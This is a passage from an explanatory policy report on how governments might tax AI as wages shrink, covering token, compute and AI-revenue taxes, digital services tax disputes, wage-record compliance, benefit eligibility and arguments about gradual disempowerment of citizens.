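Such a tax would have to be very large to change the decision in the example. An employer who owed $30,000 for dismissing the $100,000 worker would recover that amount from the savings in less than five months. The employer could also avoid the tax by waiting for workers to leave and not replacing them.

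The tax could also discourage hiring. If an employer thinks there is a one-in-five chance of having to lay off a new recruit, a $30,000 layoff tax adds $6,000 to the expected cost of hiring that person. That is nearly as much as a year of the employer's payroll tax. A firm unsure about its future needs might buy AI from the start instead. Muresianu makes a similar criticism of experience rating, which he says also leads firms to use independent contractors. The harm would fall mainly on young people and others looking for work. The fall in junior employment and the Burning Glass Institute's figures both suggest that firms have so far reduced office work mainly by hiring less. A layoff tax would not apply to reduced hiring and might encourage it.

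Wamhoff and colleagues consider a tax on firms that use machines for work Congress has reserved for people. The tax would treat new and established firms alike, but Congress would have to list that work and keep revising the list. Katz considers higher capital taxes for firms that cut staff after investing, but warns that too many other things affect employment. A firm that cut staff because it lost its main customer could pay more tax just as it ran short of money.

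Any special rate for automation would also give firms a reason to relabel what they buy, and Zwick expects an automation tax to create plenty of work for accountants. After Congress introduced bonus depreciation, consultants began helping companies reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment so that they could deduct the cost sooner.

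## Whether the new tax bases can be measured and kept in the country

Companies can relabel equipment easily, but wages are much harder to disguise. The worker knows what the employer paid, the job is usually in the country that collects the tax, and lawyers settled long ago what counts as pay. Any replacement for wages lacks some of these advantages. Five questions show which ones:

1. Can a law define the base clearly?
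2. Does someone other than the taxpayer record it?
3. Does it stay stable as technology changes?
4. Does it stay in the country when a government taxes it?
5. Does it track the work that people no longer do?

| Base | Clear in law? | Recorded by others? | Stable? | Stays in the country? | Tracks lost work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Yes | Mostly, on business buyers' invoices | Yes | Mostly | No |
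| Profit | Yes, with many disputes | Partly, in audited accounts | Mostly | No, companies book it abroad | Only if the employer keeps the saving |
| AI revenue | Partly, since other products include AI | Mostly, on business buyers' invoices | Mostly | Yes, if the tax follows the customer | Partly |
| Tokens | Partly, since each company counts differently | Partly, in cloud providers' logs | No | Yes, if the tax follows the customer | Weakly |
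| Compute | Yes for chips, no for AI use | Partly, in chip sales and cloud bills | No | No | Weakly |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, unless a data centre generates its own | Partly | Existing data centres stay, new ones may not | Weakly |
| Robots | No | Partly, on purchase invoices | No | Mostly | Partly, for physical work |

Consumption does best on the first four questions. About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government, so their tax authorities already know how to run one. A business that reclaims VAT needs an invoice, which gives the tax authority a second record of the sale. Households don't reclaim VAT, so sales to them are the easiest to hide.

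The fifth question matters only for some taxes. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen argue that a government should choose the base to suit the tax's purpose. If a tax is meant to discourage something, its base should track that thing as closely as possible and be something companies can reduce. A tax meant to redistribute gains can be based on profit or revenue, even if these have little to do with any particular layoff. On this reasoning, a government that only wants to replace lost payroll tax can tax consumption, but one that wants employers to keep workers needs a measure of how many are replaced, and none of the seven bases provides a good one.

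Every tax base specific to AI is hard to define. A company that adapts someone else's model might or might not count as an AI developer, and a tax on all training would discourage such companies from tailoring models to their customers. Companies can avoid a tax on AI companies by splitting into several firms, or a tax on AI activities by calling those activities something else. Faivre and Cen suggest relying on companies' own advertising, so that a firm that markets an AI product would pay tax on all its data-centre activity. This would work while the AI label attracts customers, but once most software contains AI, a company could drop the label and lose few of them.

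### A fixed tax on tokens when prices fall

Holtz-Eakin asked Bloomberg Government how anyone could "actually identify one token". AI companies do it every day to bill their customers, but a unit that works for billing can still be a poor unit for tax. Suppose a company sells one trillion tokens at $10 per million, for $10 million. A levy of $0.20 per million tokens raises $200,000, the same as a 2% tax on sales. The two taxes diverge when the price falls:

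| Tokens sold | Price per million | Sales | Levy of $0.20 per million | 2% tax on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $10 | $10 million | $200,000, or 2% of sales | $200,000 |
| 1 trillion | $1 | $1 million | $200,000, or 20% of sales | $20,000 |
| 10 trillion | $1 | $10 million | $2 million, or 20% of sales | $200,000 |

The fixed levy protects revenue when prices fall, but it then takes a much larger share of the price. The percentage tax stays at 2%, so its revenue falls with prices and recovers only if customers buy more.

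*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarises the objections of Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes, who estimates that token prices fall roughly 200-fold a year. At that rate, a $10 price would fall to five cents in a year, and the $0.20 levy would be four times the price. Prices probably fall this fast only for a fixed level of performance, because many customers keep switching to newer and more expensive models. A government could reset the levy every year to 2% of the average price. Even then, a $0.20 levy would be a 50% tax on a small model that sells for $0.40 per million tokens, but a 0.8% tax on one that sells for $25.

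AI developers can also change the number of tokens counted, because each designs its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same contract into 5,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the company can double its price per token and charge the customer the same amount while owing half the levy. Irwin and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because they expect companies to save energy by using fewer tokens. A fixed levy per token would also tax Greek speakers twice as heavily as English speakers if Greek text took twice as many tokens. Separate rates for each language could prevent this, but officials would have to revise them as new tokenizers came out.

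A dishonest company could go further by reporting a cheaper model than the one it ran, or by leaving out the hidden tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers. But it wants to show customers a high token count and the tax authority a low one, so officials could compare its tax return with the invoices its business customers received.

### AI that nobody buys separately

To apply a percentage tax to AI sales, officials need a price for the AI. Suppose a software company charges $30 a month for an office package and adds an AI assistant without raising the price. It could tell the tax authority that the assistant is free. If the company also sells the assistant separately for $10, officials could use that price, and a 3% tax would bring in $0.30. If the company buys $2 of tokens from a model provider to run the assistant, they could tax that sale instead and collect $0.06. A 20% VAT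 would raise $6 from the package without anyone deciding how much of it is AI.

Some companies use AI without buying or selling it. A search company might answer queries with its own model, and a bank might train one to check loan applications. Casar's bill would tax the market value of the tokens used in these cases, but a model that a company never sells has no market price. Officials would have to use the price of a similar model, and the company would argue for choosing a cheap one.

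Open-weight models also let ordinary employers avoid a tax on AI services. A law firm that spends $1 million a year on these services would owe $100,000 under a 10% tax. It could avoid the tax by running a free model on its own servers, and would do so if the switch raised its other costs by less than $100,000. Under a 3% tax, it would save only $30,000. Faivre and Cen think a low enough tax would not be worth avoiding, at least for companies that use AI as a tool and do not sell it. They also suggest combining a tax on AI services with one on data centres' electricity and water, which would cover both training and companies' internal use.

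Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models a core problem for their plan. They suggest studying an international registry of advanced chips and ways for the chips to report how companies use them. A registry could cover a data centre with thousands of chips, but it would miss a small model running on ordinary office computers. It would identify who owned the chips but wouldn't show whether the chips had replaced any workers.

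A tax on bought computing power has a similar weakness, because the largest companies build their own data centres. The government could also tax their internal use, but without a sale price, it would have to charge by the hour or some other unit. An hour on a new chip can produce far more than an hour on an old one, so officials would have to keep adjusting the charge.

### Server, seller or customer

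A Spanish insurer pays €1 million a year to the Irish subsidiary of an American AI company, whose model runs on servers in Sweden. Sweden could tax the service if the law used the server's location, Ireland if it used the seller's, and Spain if it used the customer's.

The AI company can change the location of the data centre and of the seller. It can send the insurer's questions to a data centre in another country and build its next one there too. Moving the seller may take only a new contract with another subsidiary. Wossnig notes that British and European customers of a company like OpenAI already deal with its Irish subsidiary or its American parent.

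Customers are harder to move, particularly households. EU rules already require companies that sell digital services to households to work out where the buyer lives, using evidence such as the billing address and the country of the buyer's bank. Businesses can shift their purchases abroad more easily. If Spain taxed AI services without refunding business customers, the insurer could have a Swiss affiliate buy AI for the whole group. Spain would then have to tax the service where employees use it. The insurer would have less reason to do this under a VAT, which businesses can usually reclaim, though insurers often cannot reclaim all of it.

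Friedman and Palmer Luckey, a technology entrepreneur, warn that American token taxes would help foreign AI providers. A tax on American sellers would do so, because a Chinese company could undercut them by the amount of the tax. A tax on sales to American customers would instead apply to both American and Chinese sellers and leave American exports untaxed. But the government would still have to collect it from foreign sellers, and it would raise nothing when Americans downloaded a Chinese open-weight model for free.

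### A simulation of servers and profits moving abroad

Wossnig uses a model with 2,000 households to study how much tax a country can collect when foreigners own the AI it uses. In the main version, a foreign company charges a licence fee well above its costs, and payments equal to about 13% of national output leave the country each year. Domestic firms deduct the fee from their taxable profit, and competition drives down their other returns, so corporate tax raises almost nothing.

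| Tax added to corporate tax | Revenue, as % of output | Domestic capital owned by foreigners at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees sent abroad, with the money paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| The taxes on robots and AI revenue together | 5.2 | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots have to be where they work, but it doesn't tax the rent in the licence fee. In Wossnig's model, foreign ownership grows because the AI company uses its income to buy domestic firms. When most of the servers then move abroad, revenue from the tax on AI revenue stays at about 3.7% of output because the tax is designed to apply to AI's value in the country regardless of where the servers are.

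Moving the profit does more damage. When the foreign owner can record part of the licence fee in a low-tax country, combined revenue from the taxes on AI revenue and licence fees falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%, and foreign ownership of domestic capital rises from 34% to 48%. Wossnig concludes that governments should worry more about the accounting rules that decide where companies report income than about data centres.

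Wossnig chose the size of the rent to illustrate the mechanism, so these percentages are not forecasts. Leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026. A 30% tax on licence fees would exceed the limits in most tax treaties. The ownership figures assume that the AI company spends all its income on buying domestic firms. If it instead spent the income on goods to ship home, it would own none of them.

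The taxes also look less attractive once the AI company responds to them. In one version, it offers less AI as its after-tax income falls, and output drops to about four-fifths of its untaxed level. Revenue of 7.6% of the smaller output equals about 6.1% of the original. If the country's other taxes took 25% of output, they would raise less by an amount equal to about 5% of the original output, leaving the government only about 1% of that output better off. Wossnig describes the size of this response as illustrative, but even a much smaller one would offset a good part of the revenue.

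Competition can also eliminate the tax base. If open-weight models became as good as the best commercial ones, the foreign company could no longer charge much more than its costs. Foreign ownership would shrink without any tax, but the government would have no rent left to collect.

### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

Digital services taxes are the nearest existing equivalent to a tax on AI revenue owed in the customer's country. They apply to large companies' gross revenue from services such as online advertising and marketplaces, even if the companies have no office in the country. Nineteen countries had one by December 2025 and another 21 had proposed one, according to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*.

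The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies and opposes these taxes, compiled revenue for five countries, mostly from official figures. The amounts come from CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026):

| Country | Rate | Revenue in 2021 | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | $521 million | $1,245 million |
| France (budget estimates) | 3% | $433 million | $875 million |
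| Italy | 3% | $283 million | $720 million |
| Spain | 3% | $270 million | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | $95 million | $155 million |

The 2025 amounts add up to about $3.5 billion, slightly less than the $3.6 billion that CCIA gives. Revenue has more than doubled in four years, so companies have not found an easy way to move this base abroad. Part of the growth has other causes, such as a bigger advertising market and Italy's decision to drop its threshold for domestic revenue in 2025. The amounts are small. Britain's revenue implies about $62 billion of taxed sales at a 2% rate, but that revenue is less than 1% of what the country collects from income tax and national insurance.

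Economists disagree about who bears these taxes. EconoFact gives an example in which Facebook earns $3 billion from British advertisers at its profit-maximising price, and showing another advertisement costs it nothing. A 2% tax takes $60 million, but the same price still maximises profit, so Facebook's shareholders bear the whole tax. AI services fit this example poorly because every answer uses chips and electricity. If competition has pushed the price of a service down to its cost of $10, a provider taxed at 3% of revenue must charge about $10.31 to break even. Customers would then pay most of a tax on AI revenue, unless the provider had enough market power to earn large rents.

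The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. France's tax applies only to groups with at least €750 million of revenue worldwide and €25 million in France, so few French companies pay it. The US Trade Representative (USTR) investigated France and several other countries in 2019 and 2020 under Section 301, a trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair practices. It ruled against the French tax in December 2019, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). In January 2021, USTR reached similar conclusions about the taxes in Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

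The dispute over digital services taxes escalated in 2026. In January, experts expected countries to give up these taxes in exchange for lower tariffs (Moroses, 2026, *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals*). In April, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that possible Section 301 actions were in draft (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). In mid-June, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Feng, 2026).

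On 26 June Trump extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. The tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The EU, which had just ratified its own deal with the United States, refused to back down, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026). All five taxes in the table were still in force in July. Later that month Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU over fines on technology companies rather than digital taxes.

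A country that taxed AI revenue would run the same risk. Austria collects $155 million from its tax, and a 100% tariff would threaten all its goods exports to the United States. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt token taxes together, since the United States would find it harder to punish the whole EU than one member. But the EU's plan for a digital levy has stalled. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to digital services it does not yet cover. A VAT applies to both domestic and foreign sellers, which makes it harder to portray as a tax on American companies.

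### Earlier moves away from wages

Governments have considered or made similar changes before, usually to encourage hiring or investment. The simplest was in 2017, when South Korea cut large companies' tax credit from 3% to 1% for equipment that raises productivity. This added 20 million won to the after-tax cost of a robot priced at 1 billion won. The law already listed the equipment that qualified, so officials did not have to define a robot. The evaluation that Faivre and Cen cite suggests that the change may have created jobs cheaply, but the effect of a 2% rise in cost is weak evidence for what would happen under a tax large enough to replace payroll tax.

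In Germany, politicians and trade unionists have proposed a "machine levy" since the late 1970s. Employers would pay pension contributions on their value added, which includes profit, interest and depreciation as well as wages. Suppose a steelworks and a care agency each produce €10 million of value added, but the steelworks pays €4 million in wages and the care agency pays €9 million. A 10% contribution on wages would cost the steelworks €400,000 and the care agency €900,000. A 6.5% levy on value added would raise the same total, but each would pay €650,000. Capital-intensive industries objected to paying more, and critics said the levy would weaken the link between a worker's contributions and pension. Germany never adopted it, so its effects are unknown.

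France's local business tax, the *taxe professionnelle*, was once charged on 18% of a firm's wages, 16% of the purchase price of its equipment, and the rental value of its buildings. At a local rate of 20%, an employee on €30,000 added €1,080 to the firm's yearly bill and a €30,000 machine added €960. Between 1999 and 2003 France removed wages from the base to encourage hiring, and the central government compensated local authorities for the lost revenue. The tax then fell mainly on buildings and machines, and manufacturers complained that it penalised investment. In 2010 France replaced it with taxes on property and value added, at a net cost of several billion euros a year. It has been cutting the tax on value added since 2021.

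Italy's regional business tax, IRAP, came closest to the German idea. Since 1998 it has taxed firms' wages, interest and profit, and it replaced health contributions, among other charges. A firm with €1 million of wages, €100,000 of interest and €200,000 of profit would owe €50,700 at the standard 3.9% rate. If it replaced half its staff with €200,000 of AI services and kept the saving, its wages would fall to €500,000, its profit would rise to €500,000, and it would owe €42,900. Italy would lose the tax on the €200,000 the firm pays the AI supplier, unless the supplier is Italian. A VAT would avoid this loss, because it taxes the full price the final customer pays.

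Firms disliked IRAP because they could owe it even when they made a loss. In 2015 Italy let them deduct the full cost of permanent employees, which reduced revenue by several billion euros a year. If the firm in the example had only permanent staff, it would now owe €11,700 before the replacement and €23,400 after it. The deduction was meant to make hiring cheaper, but it also turned a broad tax on production into one that rises when a profitable firm automates.

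American states offer the best evidence on behaviour. When a company operates in several states, each taxes a share of its profit. Most states once set that share by averaging their percentages of the company's payroll, property and sales. More than 30 now use sales alone, hoping to attract employers. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million and has 60% of its payroll and property in a state but only 10% of its sales. The state could tax $43.3 million of the profit under the old formula, but only $10 million under the new one. If AI halved the state's share of the payroll, the taxable amount would fall to $33.3 million under the old formula and stay at $10 million under the new one. If AI cut payroll by the same proportion in every state, neither amount would change.

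The economists Austan Goolsbee and Edward Maydew estimated in 2000 that reducing the weight of payroll from a third to a quarter in a state's formula for taxing company profit raised its manufacturing employment by about 1.1%. Other states lost roughly as many jobs, so the country gained little or nothing. Kimberly Clausing later found little effect on jobs or investment. States with many factories and few customers gave up revenue for this uncertain gain, while those with many customers could collect more from companies based elsewhere. Federal law still prevents a state from taxing the profit of a company that only seeks orders for goods there, so some profit escapes state tax.

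## How fewer employees change the state's capacity and incentives

A payroll gives the tax authority both revenue and a record of what each person earns. Workers later need that record to claim a pension or unemployment benefit. Some researchers also argue that governments look after workers partly because they need workers' taxes.

### Why large employers rarely hide wages

An employer and a worker could agree to hide part of a salary and share the tax they saved, but they rarely do. Americans report 99% of their wages accurately, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. They misreport about 55% of income that nobody else reports fully to the government, such as some farm and small-business income. The IRS, the US tax authority, finds that withholding improves compliance further.

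Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner, Emmanuel Saez and two co-authors found a similar gap in Denmark in an experiment published in 2011. The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited half of a random sample of more than 40,000 people. Those audited had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported, but around 40% of the income that no one else had reported.

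Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, explain why employers do not simply join in the cheating. A large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees see them. Any one of them might show the true records to the government after a quarrel, out of conscience or by mistake. If each of *n* employees does so with probability *p*, then:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

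Suppose *p* is 1% and a firm that the government catches must pay the hidden tax plus a 20% fine:

| Employees | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of hiding $100 of tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $11 |
| 60 | 45% | $54 |
| 200 | 87% | $104 |

With these numbers, cheating stops being profitable once a firm has 179 employees. The model implies that a firm with 200 employees would start to cheat if AI allowed it to manage with 60. Random audits of Danish firms found less evasion in firms with more employees, which is consistent with the model.

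The model assumes that everyone in the firm knows about the cheating. Kleven and colleagues point out that large companies mostly evade tax on profits, through illegal tax shelters that only a few accountants understand. Dismissing 140 clerks who never saw the accounts would hardly change the risk of exposure, while replacing most of the accounting department would change it more. Bookkeeping software leaves logs that could also reveal the cheating, but the firm controls who sees them.

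Governments can partly make up for the loss of witnesses by paying the remaining ones. The IRS gives whistleblowers 15 to 30% of the money it recovers in cases worth more than $2 million. Suppose seven people share equally in a fraud and the reward is 15%. Each would have to repay a seventh of the total recovered, about 14%, but the first to report the fraud would collect 15%, so each would gain by reporting first. The reward has to be limited, because with a 20% fine, a reward above a sixth of the total recovered would let the whole group profit by cheating and then reporting itself. Real whistleblowers also risk their careers, so it would usually take more than seven people to make a fraud unsafe.

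The spread of employment helped governments start taxing ordinary people. *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System* (Jensen, 2022) compares 100 countries and follows the United States from 1870 and Mexico from 1960. As countries develop, people move from self-employment into jobs as employees, first near the top of the income distribution and then further down. As this happens, the income at which people start to owe income tax also moves down the distribution.

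The process could reverse if displaced workers became self-employed. If a former clerk earned $40,000 a year tutoring children and hid 55% of it, the clerk would pay about $2,500 in payroll tax instead of $5,700. Freelancers who work for companies are less likely to hide income, because American businesses must report payments of $2,000 or more to each contractor. A shift towards working for households would therefore hurt tax collection more than a fall in the number of employees at large firms.

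### What an AI bill tells the tax authority

Invoices from AI suppliers can replace some of these wage records, because business customers report the same purchases when they deduct them. Kleven and colleagues cite an experiment in Chile in which the tax authority threatened firms with audits. The threat had much less effect on sales reported by both buyer and seller, presumably because firms were already declaring those sales honestly.

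Electronic invoices make such comparisons faster. Since 2019, Italy has required businesses to send nearly all domestic invoices through the tax authority's system, and the European Union will require electronic reporting of cross-border sales between businesses from 2030. Neither system depends on how many people the seller employs.

Even when the tax authority has good records of a firm's sales, the firm can understate its profit by overstating its costs. When Ecuador's tax authority told firms that their declared revenue was lower than its other records suggested, many corrected their revenue, but they also raised their declared costs by about 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A company with few staff and large payments to foreign subsidiaries also has many costs it could overstate.

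Cloud providers could also report on AI companies, much as employers report on workers. Irwin and colleagues note that providers already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is used to train models or run them. A few reports could cover much of the industry, though Google and Microsoft would be reporting on themselves when they sell their own AI services.

The larger problem is that an AI bill shows what an employer spent, but not whether it kept the saving from using AI or passed it on to customers. A wage report lists who was paid and how much, which the government can use both to tax that person and to decide whether they need help. Banks and brokers report interest, dividends and share sales, so the government would still see much of the income that moved from workers to investors, but less of the rise in value of unsold shares. AI bills are therefore a good basis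 for a tax on sales but a poor substitute for wage reports in an income tax.

### Whether AI makes tax authorities stronger

AI could also help officials find people who cheat on their taxes. Johnson, who once ran research at the IRS, says the agency uses machine learning to identify unreported income. The IRS has also tested AI models for choosing which returns to examine in its research audits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked the IRS to document how it had chosen those models, and the IRS did so by August 2025.

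The IRS projected that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time, and that it would never collect $606 billion of this. If AI helped recover a tenth of that $606 billion, the government would gain about $61 billion a year, or 3% of what payroll taxes raise.

The models need good data, and the IRS based its projections on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. A model can pick out a suspicious return, but an auditor still has to prove what the person earned. The IRS lost roughly a quarter of its staff in 2025, and its next update of the estimates is overdue. Companies can also use AI to design more complicated ways to avoid tax. Better software helps most when someone other than the taxpayer has already reported the income, so it mostly makes wage records more useful rather than replacing them.

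### What happens to someone who never gets a first job

Workers have their own reasons to want accurate wage records. In Japan, people who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefit even if their employer never paid the contributions. Kleven and colleagues mention that these claims help officials catch employers who cheat.

AI seems so far to have reduced hiring of beginners more than it has caused layoffs, and benefits designed for laid-off workers don't cover people who have never had a job. American states calculate unemployment benefit from wages earned in a recent period, usually about a year, so a 22-year-old who leaves university with no wage record and finds no work gets nothing, however long the search lasts.

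The gap widens with age. Social Security pays a retirement pension only to people with 40 "credits", and nobody can earn more than four a year. In 2026 a credit requires $1,890 of earnings, so a person needs at least $7,560 a year for ten years. The pension itself depends on average monthly pay over the 35 best years, with zeros for any missing years. Under the 2026 formula, it replaces 90% of the first $1,286 of that average, 32% of the part up to $7,749 and 15% of the rest. For someone who earned $50,000 a year after adjustment for wage growth, and who claims at the full retirement age, the result is:

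| Years of work at $50,000 | Credits | Monthly pension |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 140 | $2,079 |
| 20 | 80 | $1,508 |
| 10 | 40 | $1,071 |
| 9 | 36 | $0 |
| 0 | 0 | $0 |

The formula treats people with short careers generously once they qualify. Someone with ten years of work gets about half the pension of someone with 35. But a worker who loses their job to AI after nine years of work gets no pension, even though the worker and the employer have together paid $55,800 into the system. A few small jobs later in life would be enough to qualify, and a married worker can instead claim up to half of a spouse's pension.

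Other benefits have similar conditions. People over 65 who lack enough work credits, either their own or a spouse's, must pay up to $565 a month for Medicare's hospital insurance, which most others get free. Disability insurance usually also requires recent work. The earned income tax credit, one of the largest American payments to low-income families, is zero for someone who earns nothing.

Some help for poor people has no such test. Supplemental Security Income pays up to $994 a month to people who are over 65 or disabled and have almost no savings. But Congress has been adding work conditions to other programmes. Most adults without children can receive food assistance for only three months in three years unless they work or train for 80 hours a month. From January 2027, states must apply a similar 80-hour test to many adults on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with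 low incomes. Study and volunteering can count, so a young person without a job could keep Medicaid, but they would have to prove their hours every few months without an employer to report them.

Some other countries tie public pensions less closely to wages. Britain gives people credits towards the state pension while they claim unemployment benefit, and New Zealand and the Netherlands base their public pensions on years of residence. The United States could copy either approach, but it would then need another source of money. Social Security could also lose some of its political protection, which comes from people's belief that they earned their benefits.

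### Trust funds that run short when people need them

By law, Social Security can pay benefits only from its own trust funds. The old-age fund is already likely to run out in the early 2030s, after which pensions would be limited to whatever money comes in. Because payroll taxes supply 90% of the fund's income, a 10% fall in taxable wages would reduce that income by 9%. Displaced workers would earn smaller pensions, but this would offset little of the lost income for decades.

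Unemployment insurance reacts faster to job losses, and it can make people slightly more expensive to employ just when jobs are scarce. Layoffs raise the number of claims while reducing the payroll that employers pay contributions on. A state whose fund is empty can borrow from the federal government. If it does not repay the loan within about two years, every employer in the state pays an extra $21 a year per worker, rising by $21 each year.

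Congress can also put general revenue into these programmes. In 2020 it created a temporary benefit for people outside normal unemployment insurance, including some who had been about to start a job when the pandemic began. This showed that Congress can waive the requirement for a work record within weeks, but the requirement helps guard against fraud. Many states at first let applicants for the new benefit certify their own circumstances, and official estimates of fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes exceed $100 billion.

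### Why a government might care less about people it does not tax

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them. Governments wanted educated workers to tax and loyal soldiers to fight, so they built schools and extended political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the police. AI could supply the revenue, the administration and much of the security force, and the state would then lose less by ignoring what people want.

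In their view, taxing AI and paying people an income does not solve this problem and may make it worse. The government would gain power over citizens because they would depend on it for income, and citizens would lose the influence they had when their taxes funded it. This objection applies to most plans for replacing wages, including payments from a public fund of AI shares.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money and can remove them from power. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to pay for schools, because educated workers would no longer increase its tax revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but that would not make the state fund them.

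Both works rely on research into "rentier states", which are funded by oil or other resources instead of taxes on their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and because oil states still need people to run them.

AI profits are harder for governments to capture than oil profits, which weakens the comparison. Oil is the easiest industry to tax, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), and its high starting costs favour state ownership. An AI company can move its profits abroad, and private investors own most of the industry. Governments may therefore fail to collect the money that is supposed to make them independent of their citizens. Power would then shift to the companies, a possibility Drago and Laine also consider.

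### What oil did to different countries

Oil money has not always led rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people still lived in severe poverty.

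Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much rulers feared losing power. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s and spent heavily on public services, while Equatorial Guinea's president could keep the money within a small group. This supports Drago and Laine's second reason for rulers to care about people. It also contradicts Irwin and colleagues' claim that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

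Researchers also disagree about whether oil prevents democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data from 113 countries, that oil exporters were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo then followed individual countries over longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general harm to democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over foreign oil companies and started to keep most of the profits. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, attribute the apparent worldwide pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

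If Andersen and Ross are right, the important factor is how much of the money the government controls. A fund that owned half of every large AI company, as Senator Sanders proposes, would then resemble a nationalised oil industry more than a 3% tax on AI sales would. *It's the rents, stupid!* blames the damage on patronage and on competition for the money, and argues that impartial institutions can limit it.

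Norway had such institutions, and free elections, long before it found oil in 1969. But it is only a partial test of the theory, because it kept taxing wages. Drago and Laine estimate that oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start resembling those of these oil states. The United States is still far from that point, since corporate tax from all industries supplies only about 7.5% of federal receipts.

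### A tax experiment in Congo

The best evidence that taxes themselves make people demand more from their government comes from a much poorer place, Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studied a property tax there. The provincial government sent collectors door to door in neighbourhoods that Weigel chose at random from the city's 356. Most residents had never been asked to pay a formal tax before.

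The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in time and transport. Nearly nine in ten owners did not pay, so being asked for money may have been enough to get people's attention.

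Weigel's study is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between oil states because it used random selection. However, Weigel measured the effects of a weak state starting to tax people, which might differ from the effects of a strong state stopping. Many people in Kananga had their first official contact with the state through the tax collector. An American who no longer paid payroll tax would still have a vote and a Social Security number, and would probably still pay local property or sales tax.

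### Votes, courts and customers

American history also gives reasons to doubt that democracy depends on taxing wages. In 1939 only about four million people owed federal income tax, yet far more could vote, although southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. The Constitution now forbids denying people the vote in federal elections for failing to pay any tax. Retired people pay little payroll tax, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions.

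Courts can stop officials from denying someone a benefit that the law provides, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to Social Security, so Congress can reduce it. People without jobs would therefore have to defend their benefits mainly through elections.

People without jobs would also have some power as customers, because AI companies need someone to buy their products. That power is weak if the customers' money comes from the government. Suppose a state pays someone $1,000 a month and charges a 20% VAT. When the person spends the money, the state gets back about $167 of its own money, so it has no financial reason to keep the person happy. Kulveit and co-authors also expect companies to sell more to other AI-run businesses as households' share of spending falls.

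Their strongest reply is that elections constrain a government only if officials and police officers respect the result, and people in those jobs can refuse an illegal order. A government that had automated its police and administration would face fewer refusals, regardless of what it taxed. Losing wage taxes alone is therefore a modest danger in a country with secure elections, but a greater one where a ruler already controls the courts and the security forces.

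Alaska comes closest to testing this in a rich democracy. It abolished its income tax in 1980, after oil money began to arrive, and Alaskans stayed interested in the state's finances. In 1999, politicians asked voters whether the state could fund public services with some of the income from the oil fund that pays residents' yearly dividend, and 83% said no. But the state has since cut the dividend below the amount set by its old formula, and Alaskans still pay federal tax on their wages.
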